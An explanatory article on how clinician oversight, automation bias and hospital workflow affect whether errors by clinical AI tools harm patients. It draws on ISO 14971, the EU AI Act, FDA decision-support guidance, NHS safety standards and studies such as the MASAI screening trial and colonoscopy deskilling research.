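# How clinician oversight, automation bias and workflow shape harm from clinical AI

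## How an AI error reaches a patient

Clinical AI is software that uses a patient's data to give clinicians information such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score, a warning or the patient's place in a queue. Hospitals use these tools to sort scans, watch for patients who are getting worse and suggest treatments. Every tool is sometimes wrong, but an error harms a patient only if it affects their care. A tool's safety therefore depends on how people handle its errors as well as how many it makes.

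Researchers and regulators disagree about how well the people between an AI system and a patient protect the patient from its errors. Some treat the clinician who reviews the output as the main safeguard. Others think clinicians catch too few errors to fill that role, or that staffing, queues and local rules matter more than any one reviewer. Much of their vocabulary comes from engineering standards for medical devices, and the rest from psychologists who studied pilots.

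### From hazard to harm

Manufacturers of medical devices, including software, analyse risk using ISO 14971, an international standard whose third edition dates from 2019. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by Jos van Vroonhoven, convener of the working group responsible for the standard, gives its definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. With clinical AI, the concern is the patient's health. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

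In a hypothetical case, an emergency department uses an AI triage tool to check head CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images) for bleeding inside the skull. The tool moves scans with suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologists' reading list. An elderly man who takes a blood thinner comes in after a fall. The tool misses his bleed, so his scan drops behind the flagged ones. By the time a radiologist reads it, the bleed has grown. Treatment starts hours late, and he loses the ability to speak, which prompt treatment would have saved.

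The hazard is the missing flag on a scan that shows a bleed. The patient's wait becomes a hazardous situation once it passes the time by which someone should have read that scan. The harm is his loss of speech. If the bleed had stopped by itself, the same missing flag and the same delay would not have injured him.

| Stage | Term | Who could still stop the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finds no bleed | Hazard | The radiographer who runs the scanner may see blood on the images and phone a doctor |
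| The scan drops down the reading list | Event on the way to the hazardous situation | A radiologist who looks over the whole list may notice the patient's age and blood thinner and read the scan out of turn |
| Emergency staff wait for a report | Event on the way to the hazardous situation | A nurse or doctor at the bedside may see that the man is getting drowsy and demand an urgent reading |
| The time for a prompt reading passes | Hazardous situation begins | The radiologist who reaches the scan late can phone the result through at once |
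| Treatment starts late | Hazardous situation continues | The treating team can limit the damage but cannot recover the lost hours |
| The man loses his speech | Harm | Nobody |

An AI error can reach a patient even when every step works as intended. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), an unchanged adoption of ISO's guidance on the standard, has an annex on laboratory tests that lists built-in false negative rates among the hazards of normal use, when the device works as intended and the user follows every instruction. The same holds for a triage tool. If it finds 95 of 100 bleeds, as the manufacturer promised, the other five patients still go to the back of the queue.

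### Why a person usually stands in between

Incorrect information cannot injure a patient directly, as a scalpel or a frayed wire can. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, makes this point in its advice to manufacturers and describes incorrect information as one element in a chain of causes.

Regulators call the result indirect harm. In the European Union, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) describes it as harm that follows from a medical decision, or an action taken or not taken, based on information from a device. Its examples include delayed diagnosis, delayed treatment and absence of treatment. A later revision added a question about laboratory tests. According to RAPS's *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance*, the group expects most harm from these tests to be indirect because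 they are performed on specimens rather than on bodies. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that Britain's medicines regulator also considers software more likely to cause indirect harm, such as a misdiagnosis, than direct harm.

Some errors reach the patient without passing through a clinician. The Coordination Group's examples of malfunction include a device whose software error delivers the wrong dose directly to the patient. The triage tool is an intermediate case. It re-sorts the list automatically, so no doctor decides to make the man wait. The error gets through because nobody steps in, and it is easy to overlook afterwards because the record contains no bad decision.

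The closest detailed precedent is the analysis of laboratory tests in an annex to the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, which has been superseded but survives in national adoptions such as Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009). The annex splits the path to harm into four probabilities: that the device produces an incorrect result, that the laboratory fails to notice the error and reports the result, that the physician fails to recognise it as incorrect and acts (or does not act) because of it, and that this injures the patient. When an AI tool feeds directly into a reading list, nothing takes the laboratory's place in checking the output before a clinician sees it.

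The remaining layer of protection depends on the physician recognising a wrong result. The Standards Malaysia text gives three reasons why a physician might do so: the value may be physiologically impossible, it may not fit the patient's condition, or other data may contradict it. The first doesn't help when an AI tool fails to flag a bleed on a head scan, because most head scans show no bleed and a missing flag looks normal. Only the patient's condition or the images themselves can reveal the error. The newer guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes the same problem with laboratory results, where clinicians tend to question large errors and accept plausible ones.

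For false negatives, the older annex also covers what happens if the condition goes untreated, whether doctors could find it by other means, and whether the urgency of the case leaves time to confirm a result. A missed bleed in a patient on a blood thinner is high-risk on all three counts.

### P1, P2 and the place of clinician review

Risk analysts often express the probability of harm as P1 × P2. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm.

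The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance illustrates this with a live wire under the cover of a device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01), it falls off the wire (0.10), the user switches the device on (0.10) and the user removes the cover (0.10). Multiplying these gives P1, the probability that the user is exposed to 220 volts, which is one in 100,000. P2 depends on the injury, and is 0.10 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death.

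The start of exposure is fairly clear with a wire, although the 2007 edition let an analyst define the hazardous situation as either the missing cover or somebody touching the terminal. The choice is much wider with information. The current guidance leaves it to the manufacturer, and its examples for laboratory tests include both a clinician receiving an incorrect result and a delay in therapy. The clinician's judgement comes between those two events.

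The Johner Institute discusses a similar problem, in which a software bug displays the wrong medicine to a patient, who takes it and goes into allergic shock. An analyst can call either the wrong display or the wrong medicine the hazard, since both fit the standard's definition of a potential source of harm. If the display is the hazard, however, the case no longer strictly fits the definition of a hazardous situation, because the patient is not physically exposed to the display. The institute advises manufacturers to pick one usage and keep to it.

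For the head CT, the choice of where the hazardous situation starts determines whether clinician review belongs to P1 or P2. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool misses 5% of bleeds, staff catch half of those misses in time, and one in five patients whose treatment runs late is injured. If the hazardous situation starts when the unflagged scan appears on the list, P1 is 0.05. P2 covers both the staff's failure to catch the miss and the resulting injury, so it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the hazardous situation starts when treatment begins to run late, P1 includes the staff's failure and is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, while P2 is 0.2. Either way, the probability of harm is 0.005, or five in every thousand patients with a bleed.

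Both analyses give the same total probability of harm, but they count the clinician's contribution in different places. If staff are trained to catch 80% of misses, the display-based analysis shows a lower P2 and an unchanged P1, while the care-based analysis shows a lower P1 and an unchanged P2. Two hospitals could therefore report the same improvement under different headings, and a reader who compared their P1 figures would conclude that only one had improved. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* follows the display-based reading. It treats software as contributing to P1 and places factors outside the software, such as a clinician acting on its output, under P2.

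The choice of where the hazardous situation starts matters more when data are missing. If an analyst can estimate only one of the two probabilities, the guidance permits setting the other to 1 as a cautious default. It lists software failure among the probabilities that are hard to estimate. In the display-based analysis, setting P1 to 1 gives an estimated probability of harm of 0.10, because P2 still accounts for the errors clinicians catch. The care-based analysis counts those catches in P1, so the same default removes them and the estimate doubles to 0.2. If P2 is the unknown instead, the default removes clinician review from the display-based analysis but keeps it in the care-based one. Anyone who reads a risk file for a clinical AI tool should therefore find out where the hazardous situation starts before looking at the numbers.

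For studying what clinicians contribute, it is more convenient to define the hazardous situation as starting when care begins to follow the wrong output. An error that somebody catches before then is a hazardous situation avoided, and the interception rate is the share of harmful AI outputs that clinicians stop before care follows them. A caught error may still have to be reported to regulators. British guidance on *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* treats an incident as reportable if it could have caused serious deterioration without the action that a patient or professional happened to take.

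Sources also differ on what counts as "harm". *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Digital Health Interventions*, by Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis, applies the ISO terms to health AI in Britain and lists incorrect diagnosis and delay in diagnosis as harms. The Medical Device Coordination Group also calls a delayed diagnosis indirect harm, but the ISO guidance classes a delay in therapy as a hazardous situation. Under the strict definition, the delay is the exposure and the harm is the resulting injury. A study that counts delays as harm will therefore find far more of it than one that counts injuries, even in the same hospital.

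### Automation bias and related terms

Whether staff catch an AI error depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the mid-1990s, in research on computer aids in aircraft cockpits. In flight simulators, they and their colleagues found that professional pilots missed faults the automation had not flagged. Pilots also shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Mosier and Skitka proposed that people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching for and weighing evidence.

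The field's names for two kinds of mistake come from those cockpit failures. A commission error is following wrong automated advice. If the triage tool mistakes a harmless calcium deposit for blood, and a doctor reverses the patient's blood thinner because of the flag, the patient faces a needless risk of clots. An omission error is missing something because the automation did not flag it, as when a radiologist sees no flag on the elderly man's scan, skims the images and misses the bleed.

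Bias may have played no part in the example. If thirty scans were ahead of the man's and one radiologist was on duty, nobody had looked at his scan yet, so nobody had misjudged it. The delay and the injury are the same either way, but the remedies have little in common, since teaching a radiologist to be sceptical does not help with a scan the radiologist has not opened. Investigators who label every missed AI error as automation bias overlook this difference.

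Trust and reliance also don't always match. Trust is what a clinician believes about a tool, and reliance is whether the clinician acts on its output. A radiologist may think the triage tool is poor and still depend on it all night, because the software sets the order of the list and there is no time to re-sort it by hand. A colleague may think highly of the tool and check every scan anyway because the department requires it. Predicting either one's reliance from a questionnaire about trust would give the wrong answer. Clinicians can also rely on a tool too little. Harrison and colleagues list reluctance to trust AI-based decisions as a safety issue alongside over-reliance. Ignoring a correct flag delays treatment, as does a tool's failure to raise one.

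When an AI alert fires or a clinician disagrees with the tool, an escalation protocol sets out who must be told, how fast, and who makes the decision. For the head CT, it might allow any emergency doctor to phone the duty radiologist about an unflagged scan and require the radiologist to open it within fifteen minutes. Without such a protocol, a nurse who notices that the man is drowsy has no reliable way to get his scan read.

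Workflow adaptation is any change, planned or not, that local staff make to their work after a tool arrives. A department might decide that no head scan waits more than an hour, whatever its place on the list, which would have saved the man's speech. Or it might slip into treating "no flag" as a provisional all-clear and send patients to the waiting room. The chance that a missed bleed ends in injury is quite different in these two cases, even though the manufacturer tested the same software.

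### Amplifying or attenuating, compared with what?

Whether clinicians make harm from an AI's errors more or less likely depends on the baseline used for comparison. The baseline could be the AI acting alone, with nobody able to overrule it, or the care the same patients would have had without the AI.

With the same invented figures, the AI alone misses 50 bleeds in 1,000 patients who have one. Assuming that staff read every flagged scan in time, only those 50 patients get late treatment, and ten of them are injured. If staff also catch half the misses, 25 patients get late treatment and five are injured, which is half the harm that occurs with the AI alone.

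Without the tool, radiologists would read scans in order of urgency as judged by the emergency doctors. Suppose that 15 of the 1,000 patients would then get late treatment and three would be injured. The tool has therefore raised the number of injuries from three to five, even though clinicians limited the harm from its mistakes. This could easily happen. For example, an emergency doctor might have marked the elderly man's scan as urgent because of the blood thinner, and the automatic sorting might have overridden that mark.

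In a more crowded hospital, 60 patients might wait too long without the tool, leading to 12 injuries. If staff there also caught half of the tool's errors, using it would cut injuries to five. The tool would reduce injuries in this hospital but increase them in the other, even though staff catch the same share of its errors in both.

Clinician review does not necessarily reduce harm, even compared with the AI acting alone. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag can cause an injury that the AI would have prevented.

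Clinicians using AI can be compared with the AI alone or with care without the AI, and the two comparisons need different evidence. An experiment that gives clinicians wrong AI advice and counts how many reject it makes the first comparison, but it cannot show whether patients are better off with the tool. That requires a trial comparing care with and without the tool, which may reveal very little about who caught which error.

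## The case for clinician review as a safeguard

Regulators in Europe and the United States, and many doctors' organisations, treat the clinician who reads an AI output as a safeguard against its errors. On this view, a wrong output is bad advice that a trained professional will often recognise and is free to reject. The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that software should assist a doctor's judgement, not replace it. For devices that can choose a treatment and carry it out with little or no action by the user, the final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2 (2026), international guidance on machine learning in medical devices, describes human oversight as "critical for their safe application".

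A clinician usually has information about the patient that the software lacks. The triage tool in the head CT example has the images and perhaps a few fields from the request form. The emergency doctor has examined the elderly man, heard from his daughter that he has been muddled since the fall, and seen the blood thinner in his notes. Any of these would be a reason to get the scan read soon, whether or not the tool found the bleed.

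People and software also tend to make different mistakes. Radiologists get tired and lose their place when the phone rings. A model has neither problem, but it can learn to rely on irrelevant details in its training data. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. Someone who knows dogs would spot that mistake immediately.

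A clinician can also intervene before the AI's output affects the patient, by refusing to prescribe the suggested drug or by opening a scan out of turn. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, holds them accountable for their decisions, and a doctor who may have to justify a decision has a reason to look at the evidence behind it.

### Two independent checks

Together, these points form an argument from redundancy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tool misses 5 of every 100 bleeds and a radiologist working without it misses 10. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the radiologist will find 90% of the bleeds the tool missed, despite being worse than the tool at finding bleeds overall. Only one bleed in 200 will get past both. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe use the same reasoning when they have two radiologists read each mammogram.

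The calculation fails if the radiologist and the tool tend to miss the same bleeds. The five that the tool misses may be small, faint ones that the radiologist would miss too, so review would catch none of them. Or the radiologist might have found all five alone, but looks less carefully after seeing no flag. A reviewer's errors may therefore be independent of the tool's when the reviewer works alone, but not when using the tool.

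### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. A manufacturer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both.

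The article then requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The article names automation bias and requires the manufacturer to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Because this duty concerns awareness, a manufacturer could arguably meet it with a warning in the training material, whether or not the warning changes what anyone does.

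Hospitals have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. The Act does not specify how much time those people need.

Makers of medical devices do not yet have to follow these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that manufacturers need to comply were late. According to a European Parliament summary, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm's briefing, confirms the 2028 date for medical devices and notes that the Act will apply on top of the existing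 device regulations.

The Omnibus also softened a rule relevant to reviewers' skill. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

Article 14 may not apply directly to medical devices even in 2028. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. A separate reform of the device regulations, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would go further. Sebastian Fischer of the certification body TÜV SÜD said at an event covered by RAPS that the device regulations would take precedence and absorb the Act's requirements for medical AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports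 that the committee has since largely kept the Commission's text. The regulatory scientist Stephen Gilbert told Medical Device Network it was uncertain whether all of the Act's requirements would carry over, and called those on human oversight "completely needed".

### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from medical device regulation partly because clinicians can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Fourth, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical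 Decision Support Software*, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Suppose a program suggests a lower dose of an antibiotic because a patient's kidneys are failing. If it shows the blood result and the dosing guideline it used, a doctor can check both within a minute or so. Congress in effect decided that this kind of check is enough protection. If a program gives only a risk score and doesn't show what produced it, the doctor has nothing to check.

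*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's interpretation in nonbinding guidance. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version that was three weeks old. According to a summary by CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA recommends telling users in plain language which patients the software is for, what inputs it needs, how its developers built and validated it, and its known limitations. It also recommends that the output show missing or unusual inputs and the patient-specific factors behind the result.

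CITI Program explains that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because clinicians have no time to review the basis for its recommendations, and that the FDA considers over-reliance especially likely in urgent settings. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that moving it to the fourth leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged, and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example from the guidance in which software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight.

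The National Law Review reports that the agency also considers how much the software automates. In 2022 the agency took a strict view of software that offers a single recommendation, reasoning that people are more likely to accept one specific answer than to weigh a list. Frier Levitt, a law firm, describes a 2026 change for cases in which only one option is clinically appropriate.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA therefore regulates the head CT tool as a device, no matter how easily a radiologist could check its work.

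In the legal test, "independently" has a narrower meaning than in the argument from two checks. A doctor who follows the program's reasoning from kidney result to dose has reviewed the basis of the recommendation, but started from the program's answer. A second opinion in the statistical sense would require the doctor to choose a dose before seeing the program's. The legal test also depends on the software's purpose, not on how many doctors actually carry out the review.

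### The NHS clinical safety standards

In England, DCB0129 sets clinical risk management requirements for organisations that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 does the same for organisations that deploy and use them. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The 2018 versions cover health IT in general and contain no special test for AI.

Under each standard, the organisation appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. It keeps a hazard log, which records what could go wrong and what the organisation has done about each hazard. It also writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

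The supplier of the head CT tool might record a missed bleed as a hazard and name the radiologist's own reading as a control. Since the supplier does not employ the radiologist, it passes responsibility for that control to the hospital, whose safety officer then has to consider whether it will work locally. If one radiologist covers three sites overnight, the reading that the supplier listed as a control may not happen.

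This local step gives the NHS standards an advantage over rules aimed only at manufacturers, because the hospital knows its own rota. Both standards also require organisations to verify that their controls work, but do not specify how. A hospital might therefore support an entry with a policy document and training records, without counting how many errors its radiologists catch.

### How a manufacturer records review as a risk control

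Device makers everywhere broadly follow the procedure in ISO 14971. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates the risk, chooses a control, verifies it and estimates the risk that remains. A hypothetical entry for the head CT tool might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool puts no flag on a scan that shows a bleed |
| Sequence of events | The scan drops down the list and nobody opens it in time |
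| Hazardous situation | A patient with an untreated bleed waits beyond the safe limit |
| Harm | Brain injury or death |
| Control | The list displays age, blood thinners and waiting time, and radiologists can open any scan out of turn |
| Check that the control exists | Testers confirm that the details appear and that scans open in any order |
| Check that the control works | Radiologists work through a simulated list containing missed bleeds, and the manufacturer counts those they reach in time |
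| Remaining risk | A new estimate that uses the result of the simulation |

ISO 14971 ranks safe design first among controls, followed by protective measures, then information and training for users. The final draft lists "human oversight with intervention mechanisms" as a protective measure. A plan for handing control back to the user and instructions for maintaining users' skills belong with information and training. A manufacturer that wants human oversight to count as a protective measure should therefore provide a way to intervene, as well as instructing radiologists in the manual to read every scan.

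ISO 14971 requires a check that a control works, and the draft suggests usability evaluation, in which representative users try out the device, as one way to do this. If testers tell radiologists that a scan is in the wrong place and ask them to move it, they learn only that the radiologists can intervene. To find out whether radiologists would notice the problem, testers have to mix wrong outputs with correct ones without warning them.

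The draft recommends judging risk by severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, which is a problem for a manufacturer without that second kind of evidence. Clinician review makes late treatment of a bleed less likely, but it does not make the resulting brain injury milder. On a strict reading, the manufacturer therefore cannot count review as reducing the risk in the file until somebody can quantify its effect.

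### Over-reliance and autonomy in the AI guidance

Two documents adapt this procedure to machine learning. One is BS/AAMI 34971, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) and AAMI, an American association for medical-device professionals, published in May 2023. BSI's catalogue lists it as current. It offers guidance and adds no requirements. According to Barbella (2023), one of its five areas of concern is "overtrust". Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* explains overtrust as users becoming so confident in a technology that they depend on it too much.

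Its international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, came out in June 2026 and excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a consultancy's review of the published text, reports that the specification's table of hazards includes overtrust, alongside possible controls. A manufacturer following the guidance would therefore be expected to consider over-reliance.

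The BSI text covers systems that change their own outputs as they learn, "with reduced or even without clinician oversight", and an annex adapts existing categories of medical software to autonomous systems, whereas the ISO specification grades autonomy on six levels, from manual support at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5. The final draft of the ISO specification advises manufacturers to evaluate the level of autonomy and warns that a high level can reduce situational awareness. It also tells them to allow for "silent" failures, which the device does not communicate to the user, such as a missed bleed.

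Neither document settles how much protection a reviewer provides. NSF mainly criticizes the ISO specification for identifying what manufacturers should worry about but rarely explaining how to measure it.

### What the view assumes, and who has to test it

Clinician review protects patients only if the reviewer has time to check the tool's output, enough information to judge it, the skill to recognise an error and the authority to act on it. The argument that two checks are safer than one also depends on the reviewer making errors independently of the tool. The rules cover some of these assumptions better than others.

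| Assumption | What the rules require or recommend | What anyone has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The FDA generally denies its exemption to software for urgent decisions | No rule sets a minimum; a hospital applying DCB0160 should consider its own staffing |
| Information | The AI Act requires instructions and an output that users can interpret; the FDA recommends showing the basis | Manufacturers can test understanding in a usability evaluation |
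| Skill | The AI Act requires hospitals to choose competent, trained overseers | No rule requires a test of whether they can spot this tool's errors |
| Authority | The AI Act requires a way to override the system and overseers with authority to use it | Manufacturers can test the override, but not whether a junior doctor dares to use it |
| Independent errors | The AI Act requires awareness of automation bias; the ISO specification lists overtrust | No rule requires a comparison of clinicians' errors with and without the tool |

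General duties could fill some of these gaps, depending on how manufacturers interpret them. Article 9 of the AI Act requires testing to ensure that a system meets the Act's requirements, including effective oversight. ISO 14971 and the NHS standards require proof that controls work. A conscientious manufacturer could read any of these as requiring it to show clinicians deliberately wrong outputs and count how many they catch. But none of them prescribes that test or sets a pass mark, so a less conscientious manufacturer can stop after showing that the override button works.

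The one-in-200 figure holds only if radiologists' misses are independent of the tool's, and this assumption gets the least attention. A manufacturer could test it by having radiologists read the same scans with and without the tool, then checking whether they missed the same bleeds as the tool. Critics of clinician review argue that they often would.

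## The case that clinician review is a weak safeguard

Sceptics argue that people are poor at reviewing the output of a machine that is nearly always right, even if a good radiologist can find a bleed that software missed, and that skill and good intentions do little to change that. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms for a 2022 paper. He concluded that people cannot perform the oversight those policies require, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them. Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter made a similar case about clinicians' vigilance in *JAMA* in 2024.

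### The ironies of automation

The argument is decades older than medical AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made it about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators must then do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

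Bainbridge called monitoring an automated system "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

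Clinicians can check the output of some tools more easily than others. A radiologist who doubts a head CT tool can look at the same images, but a nurse cannot mentally recalculate a risk score that draws on a hundred items in the patient's record.

Bainbridge also observed that people who run a process by hand notice when something they look at as part of that work goes wrong. Defenders of review can use this point. An emergency doctor who examines the elderly man to treat him may notice that he is getting drowsy, even if the doctor isn't thinking about the software. But this protection lasts only as long as clinicians keep doing the work themselves.

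### Attention when errors are rare

Bainbridge drew on experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings is a poor remedy, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

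Suppose, with invented figures, that one head scan in ten shows a bleed and the tool misses 5% of bleeds. In 1,000 scans, the tool would miss five bleeds, leaving them among roughly 900 unflagged scans. A radiologist who reads 30 unflagged scans a night would see a missed bleed about every six nights, and on the other nights none of the unflagged scans would show a bleed.

In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency by where people direct their attention. It appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring, and it affects experts as well as novices. On this account, a radiologist with a full list and a ringing phone pays less attention to a tool that is usually right because other tasks seem to need it more, not because the radiologist is lazy.

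Defenders of clinician review can answer that the half-hour limit comes from displays on which almost nothing happens. Reading head scans is probably less numbing than watching a dial, because each scan is a new image and the radiologist is also looking for fractures, tumours and strokes. But missed bleeds are still rare, so the radiologist has little reason to expect one.

### Fewer errors, weaker oversight

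Improving a tool may leave patients better off even if clinicians become less watchful as a result. Suppose an older tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians catch 60% of those errors, and the other 40 affect care. An improved tool is wrong in only 10 cases. Clinicians, who now seldom see an error, catch 30% of them, and 7 affect care.

The interception rate has halved, but the number of errors that affect care has fallen by more than 80%. So a low interception rate alone does not show that a tool is dangerous. Even without review, the improved tool would be safer than the older one, provided its errors are no more serious.

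| Situation | Errors in 1,000 cases | Share intercepted | Errors that affect care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Improved tool | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Improved tool, no review | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Slightly improved tool, inattentive clinicians | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| Improved tool after it deteriorates unnoticed | 100 | 30% | 70 |

The last two rows are less reassuring. When a tool's errors only halve, from 100 to 50, patients gain nothing unless clinicians still intercept more than 20% of them. A tool can also get worse after installation, for instance when the hospital replaces its scanners. If the improved tool slips back to 100 errors and clinicians check its output no more carefully than they did when it worked well, 70 errors affect care, far more than with the older tool. Weak oversight therefore does little harm while a tool works well, but can do much more if the tool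 gets worse.

The claim that clinician review is a weak safeguard has some basis in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a sepsis model already in use in hospitals that scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem.

The table also leaves out correct outputs that clinicians wrongly reject. Reviewing the improved tool prevents three errors in 1,000 cases. If clinicians overturn four of its 990 correct outputs, and those mistakes are as serious as the ones they prevent, review does more harm than good. With the older tool, they would have to overturn more than 60 correct outputs to cancel out the benefit of review.

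Some people conclude that clinicians should stop reviewing certain decisions. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a *JAMA* article by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI alone could outperform physicians, with or without AI, so keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. One trial in Sánchez's review is consistent with this argument. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an early large language model, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

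The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the association insists on a central role for physicians in its latest framework. The trial is also weaker evidence than it looks because it used written cases, in which someone had already questioned the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

### What a proper check costs

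Clinicians review about 17 outputs for every error they intercept with the older tool, and 333 with the improved one. A hospital manager may reasonably question whether reviewing that many is a good use of a radiologist's time.

A thorough check can take as long as doing the task unaided. If a radiologist needs four minutes to read a head scan, and just as long to be sure that an unflagged scan is clear, the tool saves no reading time on that scan. A department that bought it to speed up reading is relying on radiologists to spend less time checking. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

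Some outputs are much quicker to check than others. If the AI flags a bright patch on a scan, the radiologist may need only seconds to decide whether it is blood or calcium, but checking for findings the AI missed requires searching the whole scan. A quick review is therefore better at preventing commission errors than omission errors.

Manufacturers can make checking easier by showing how the software reached its answer, as the FDA's independent-review test encourages. But Bainbridge pointed out that people can check a computer's decisions in detail only if it uses methods and works at a pace they can follow, which may rule out a technically better method.

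The best reply to the cost argument comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez describes. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software rated each mammogram's risk, and most women with a low rating had one human reader instead of two. Reading workload was 44% lower with AI, and cancer detection was higher (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0). Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76).

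Less human checking can accompany better results when someone has planned where to check. But MASAI does not show how many of the software's errors the remaining readers caught, so a sceptic could credit the whole gain to the software.

### Skills that fade with disuse

Bainbridge also argued that operators' manual skills deteriorate without practice, and that people recall knowledge readily only if they use it often. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

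The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. Whether an examination used AI then depended on its date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

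Before their centres introduced AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in 648 unaided colonoscopies was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms. The researchers suspect that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment they cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps.

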